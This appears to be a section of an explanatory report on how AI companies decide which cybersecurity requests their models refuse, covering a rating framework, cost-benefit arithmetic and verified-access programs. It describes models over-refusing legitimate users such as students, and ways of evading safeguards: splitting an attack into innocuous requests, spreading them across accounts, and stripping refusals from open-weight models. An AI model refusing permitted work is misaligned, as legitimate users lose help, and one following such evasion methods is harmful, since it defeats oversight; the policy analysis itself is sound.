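But adoption can change quickly when a tool gets cheaper or easier to use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that capability tests can give early warning of this. A company can't wait for crime statistics before deciding what its model should refuse, because by then attackers will already be using the model. Swanda later contributed to the risk models of Murray and colleagues, which use capability tests in roughly the same way, as one input to an estimate of harm.

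### Rating a request by its content

A company can't use estimates of yearly losses to decide how to handle a particular question. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose five ratings for this purpose in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. Most of the team work at Irregular, the firm that tested GPT-6 Astra, and AISI paid for part of the research.

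The ratings don't take users' stated purpose into account, because a chatbot can't check it. In one study, three leading models refused a request whose introduction revealed a bad purpose, but carried out a request for exactly the same actions without that introduction. A rule based on stated purpose therefore mostly stops attackers who admit what they are doing. Models also wrongly refuse legitimate users, as when they refused students more often for mentioning that they had permission.

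The table applies the five ratings to two requests about the dentist's booking program. One user asks why such programs sometimes show one patient's record to another patient. The other asks a model to write an exploit for the flaw, find dental practices that use the program and attack them. The ratings in the last two columns are illustrative.

| Rating | What it measures | Explanation | Finished attack |
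|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to an attack | How much of the attacker's work the answer does | Minimal | Nearly all |
| Risk | Likely harm if the user is an attacker | Low | Medium or high |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer demonstrates | Up to 3 years' experience | 3–10 years' experience |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Moderate | Negligible |
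| Frequency | How often legitimate users ask such things | Quite common | Extremely rare |

A company still has to turn the ratings into a rule. Linder and colleagues give three example rules, the strictest of which allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. They say this rule would certainly block many useful requests, and they don't recommend any particular rule. The framework's main advantage is that people who disagree about a refusal can say which rating they dispute.

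Small technical details can change the ratings. Linder and colleagues compare two nearly identical questions about making a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a type of network device. Catalogues of attack methods put both in the same category, and a ban on the whole topic would treat them alike. But on Windows this is an everyday task that antivirus software monitors, while on the network device it is unusual, harder to do and harder to detect.

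The ratings come from experts' judgement. To develop them, the researchers looked for pairs of requests that had identical ratings but seemed to deserve different answers. They added or refined ratings until they found no more obvious examples. The experts sometimes disagreed about how much experience a task required, and their guesses about frequency depended on where they had worked. A company would also need a program to rate requests automatically, which the paper doesn't provide.

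### Where the balance tips

A simple calculation, again with invented figures, shows how the ratings fit together. It is better to answer a type of request if:

defenders' requests × benefit per answer > attackers' requests × harm per answer

| Request | Defenders' requests | Benefit each | Attackers' requests | Harm each | Total benefit | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation, public model | 999,000 | $1 | 1,000 | $100 | $999,000 | $100,000 |
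| Working exploit, public model | 500 | $100 | 500 | $2,000 | $50,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Working exploit, verified professionals | 999 | $100 | 1 | $2,000 | $99,900 | $2,000 |

The explanation is worth giving, even though 1,000 attackers also read it, because so many people use it for defence. A working exploit is valuable to professional security testers, but attackers make up too large a share of the people who would get it from a public model. If the company can find out who its users are, providing the exploit becomes worthwhile.

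Many attackers and defenders who are refused an answer would find it elsewhere, which reduces both the harm that refusing prevents and the help it withholds from defenders. If the two groups are equally good at finding alternatives, both shrink by the same proportion and the decision stays the same. Refusing becomes a worse policy only if attackers find alternatives more easily than defenders do.

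Linder and colleagues add up the defensive benefit over all users but consider the harm from one answer at a time, because a few attacks by highly capable people cause most of the damage. This makes sense if the main worry is a spy agency or a professional gang. If the worry is a large number of beginners, the harm also adds up over many users, and judging each answer separately could underestimate it.

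### Complexity as a stand-in for search

The technical complexity rating is meant to estimate how much a model adds to public material. Simple security information is usually easy to find with a search engine, so a chatbot that repeats it probably adds little. An answer that shows ten years' experience is harder to find elsewhere. A company can estimate complexity from the request alone, but it would be impractical to check every question against the whole internet.

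More complex answers are also more valuable to defenders. An expert-level answer can help an attacker do something new, but it can also help the dental practice's part-time administrator do something new. A high rating therefore means that the answer matters more, but it doesn't determine whether the model should give it.

The complexity rating is a poor substitute for uplift when the user is a complete beginner. RAND's novices gained most on the first questions in each attack chain, and early questions are often easy. The rating also doesn't measure effort. Trying a list of stolen passwords on thousands of accounts takes little expertise, but an agent that does it all night saves the attacker a lot of work. If Sanabria is right that a shortage of attackers' time protected most companies, help with simple tasks could be quite dangerous.

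Linder and colleagues suggest two additions that would partly solve these problems. One would measure the gap between the user's ability and the expertise in the answer. This would require information about the user, and a single question rarely provides enough. The other would distinguish between helping someone and carrying out the action for them, so that a company could allow the first and forbid the second. Some requests of both kinds now get the same rating.

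### An attack in harmless pieces

An attacker can get around a rule about single requests by dividing the work. If a company refused any request that would complete more than 30% of an attack, someone could split the attack into ten equal requests of 10% each, and the model would answer them all. Linder and colleagues give a real example, a spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which requests that looked minor separately helped to complete an attack. They call judging single requests "necessary but not sufficient". *Same Request, Different Outcome*, Irregular's summary of the framework for general readers, also emphasises this limitation.

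A beginner may find it harder than a spy agency would to split an attack into small questions, because that requires knowing what the pieces are. But some beginners will do it by accident, because learners ask one small question after another, which produces much the same pattern as an attacker hiding a plan.

Companies can also review whole conversations or everything an account has asked, but then they have to find a few attackers among a great many users. Suppose 100 of a million users are attackers, and a monitor catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 10,100 people, and fewer than one in 100 of them would be an attacker. The company could reasonably look more closely at these accounts, but closing them all would punish about 10,000 innocent users. An attacker can also spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models, so that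 no single company would see the whole plan.

### Who gets a less restricted model

The two best-known American AI companies have started to check who their users are. OpenAI introduced its scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company then extended it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, who got a version of its model that refused fewer legitimate security requests and could analyse compiled programs. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) interpreted this as a shift from limiting what models can do to verifying who uses them.

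In an example that OpenAI published for GPT-5.5, a user asks for an exploit for a known flaw. The ordinary model may decline and offer defensive help instead, such as a program that checks whether a system has the faulty version. The model for verified users writes the exploit and provides a deliberately vulnerable practice server to try it on. Someone who wants to protect a system can therefore get useful help from the ordinary model, but someone who needs to prove that an attack works has to apply for access.

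Anthropic was more restrictive at first, giving Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in spring 2026. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that Anthropic says these models can give guidance beyond what conventional online sources usually offer. If so, the argument that everything was already public is weaker for them than for earlier chatbots.

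Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model. Fable has strong security and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations must apply to use Mythos. A beginner who got around Fable's safeguards would therefore have access to much the same abilities as a verified professional.

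Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the models generally available in October "block most cyber work", and that the company is still trying to reduce mistaken refusals for people who want to write secure code. Fable 5.2 may be somewhat more permissive. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, although Anthropic says its safeguards are as strong as before. Both could be true if the company has become better at recognising harmless requests. Outsiders could confirm this only by testing the model with both harmful and harmless requests.

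Security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access: Defense, Red Team and Specialized (Blanco, 2026, *Anthropic unifica Glasswing y el CVP en 3 niveles de acceso*). They accept closer monitoring in return for fewer filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). The monitoring is necessary because verification isn't perfect. In the invented example above, the benefit of giving working exploits to verified professionals is about 50 times the harm. That ratio falls to about five if ten of every 1,000 people verified are attackers, and at about 50 attackers per 1,000 the harm equals the benefit.

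By late 2026 the two companies' approaches had become fairly similar, with both giving the public a restricted model and letting approved users do more. Such schemes work well for security firms, which can prove what they do and have staff to fill in the forms. The dental practice's administrator probably won't apply for special access to investigate one strange script, and students and hobbyists may be unable to show that they qualify. Beginners are therefore the most likely to be left with the restricted model, whether they want to attack or defend.

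### RAND's advice about new attackers

Aguirre and colleagues recommend that AI companies avoid enabling would-be attackers while continuing to develop advanced security capabilities. The researchers' own trial gave only weak evidence of this danger, but the later test with an agent made the danger much more pressing.

This advice is hard to follow with a chatbot because the trial's novices gained most from help getting started, which is also what security students need. A company that refused every elementary question would stop some new attackers, but it would also turn away the much larger number of people who want to learn for honest reasons.

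The advice is easier to follow with agents. A model can explain the flaw in the booking program to anyone and still decline to attack a live website unless the user shows permission to test it. This would stop beginners who depend on the agent to carry out the attack, and students could still use practice systems. Attackers might disguise a real target as a practice system, so the company would need some way to check ownership.

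RAND also recommends that researchers focus on bottlenecks, the tasks where a little more help could quickly lead to more successful attacks, like the one hard stage in the earlier seven-stage example. A company that knew which stages stop most beginners could refuse help with those and help more freely with the rest. But the bottleneck will probably move as models improve, so the company would have to keep testing.

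Two further recommendations address the lack of data. Governments should require AI companies to report how much uplift their models provide, and companies should share a database that links AI misuse to actual attacks. The database could help answer Lukošiūtė and Swanda's objection by showing which capabilities attackers use.

### How long safeguards can last

Schneier, who defended full disclosure in 2001, returned to the subject of script kiddies in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026). The essay argues that computers have separated ability from skill. In 1998, members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes, which would have required real expertise. Script kiddies needed much less expertise, and people who use AI need even less.

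Schneier's main worry is that these new attackers may gain the ability to do harm without ever learning professional ethics. Doctors know how to poison people, but few do, partly because their long training also teaches ethics. His worry is plausible, but skill doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Both suspects in the Kaikatsu Club case had done well in cybersecurity competitions.

In the essay, Schneier predicts that safeguards won't work in the long term, because people will pass around open-weight models that have none. Requiring companies to report malicious requests to the authorities would fail for the same reason, though it might gain "a few months at best". He also doesn't think companies can build a model that finds and repairs flaws but can't exploit them, since both tasks need the same knowledge.

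The argument about open models is strong, but the essay exaggerates in calling them as good as the leading ones. A six-month lag is within the range AISI found in mid-2026, and at the pace of progress AISI estimated, an open model that far behind could manage tasks a little under half as long as the leading models could.

Safeguards may also remain effective for longer against beginners than against experts. A skilled criminal can set up an open-weight model, remove its refusals and rent enough computing power to run it. A beginner is more likely to use a popular commercial product, as most of the criminals on the forums did. Safeguards will become less effective against beginners as open models become easier to install, or if someone sells unrestricted access to a good one.

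### What defenders can do with a delay

Delaying attackers by a few months could still prevent a lot of harm if defenders use the time to fix their systems. Suppose a flaw affects 10,000 organisations, and half of those still exposed install the patch every 60 days. After six months, only 1,250 remain exposed. Even if a quarter of the organisations never install it, about 3,440 remain exposed, so attackers who arrive six months late find far fewer victims.

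Defenders also need better models than attackers during the delay, or they will find the flaws no sooner. Early access for selected companies is meant to provide this head start, much as Farmer and Venema planned to give SATAN to expert sites first. OpenAI likewise argues for wide access for defenders in its cybersecurity action plan, because it doesn't expect advanced attack capabilities to remain limited to a few groups. As an example of defensive use, a commenter on Schneier's essay said their team had just spent six months using AI to check its own code and expected the program to be much harder to attack as a result.

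Progress across the whole software industry has been slower. When Anthropic (2026) announced further help for critical infrastructure and open-source projects in October, it admitted that its partners' discoveries had not yet reduced the risk enough. Experts cited in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* also consider repairs the main bottleneck, which is consistent with the small share of Anthropic's reports that had led to a patch by November.

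A single delay isn't enough either. Defenders need a head start with each new model, because it can find flaws that earlier ones missed. The delay also helps least where patches are slowest to arrive. In the example, most of the organisations still exposed after six months never patch, so the delay doesn't make them any safer.

### The Five Eyes agencies' advice

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies, which belong to Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, issued a joint statement to business leaders. It describes AI as something that "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and warns that major changes are months away, not years. The agencies don't discuss what models should refuse. They concentrate on what organisations can do themselves:

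- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside;
- install patches faster;
- replace or isolate old software that no longer gets updates;
- limit who can access important systems, and check identities properly;
- practise for a break-in and prepare to recover from one.

The agencies acknowledge that none of this is new. Its advantage is that it works whatever tool the attacker uses, including an open-weight model with no safeguards. In the expected-harm formula, the first four measures mainly reduce the chance of success, and the fifth reduces the damage. If they halved the success rate in the earlier example, from 1.5% to 0.75%, and cut the damage per attack to $8,000, the expected harm would be:

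1,500 × 2 × 0.0075 × $8,000 = $180,000

This is less than the original $200,000, even though the number of attackers has risen by half.

Another reader of Schneier's essay argued that the number of script kiddies hardly matters, because a defence that stops one will stop them all. This is mostly right for people who run the same ready-made tool, but less so for agents, which can try another approach when the first fails. A computer with no connection to the outside is still much harder for any of them to reach.

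The statement also encourages organisations to use AI defensively to find flaws earlier, notice unusual behaviour and respond faster. The broad safeguards on public models may make this difficult for organisations that don't qualify for special access.

Much of the advice assumes an organisation has a board and security staff. The dental practice has neither, but it could take the computer with the patient files off the internet, turn on automatic updates and keep a backup it has tested. The agencies also want software companies to make their products secure by default. That would probably help the practice most, because the company that sells the booking program would do the work once for all its customers.
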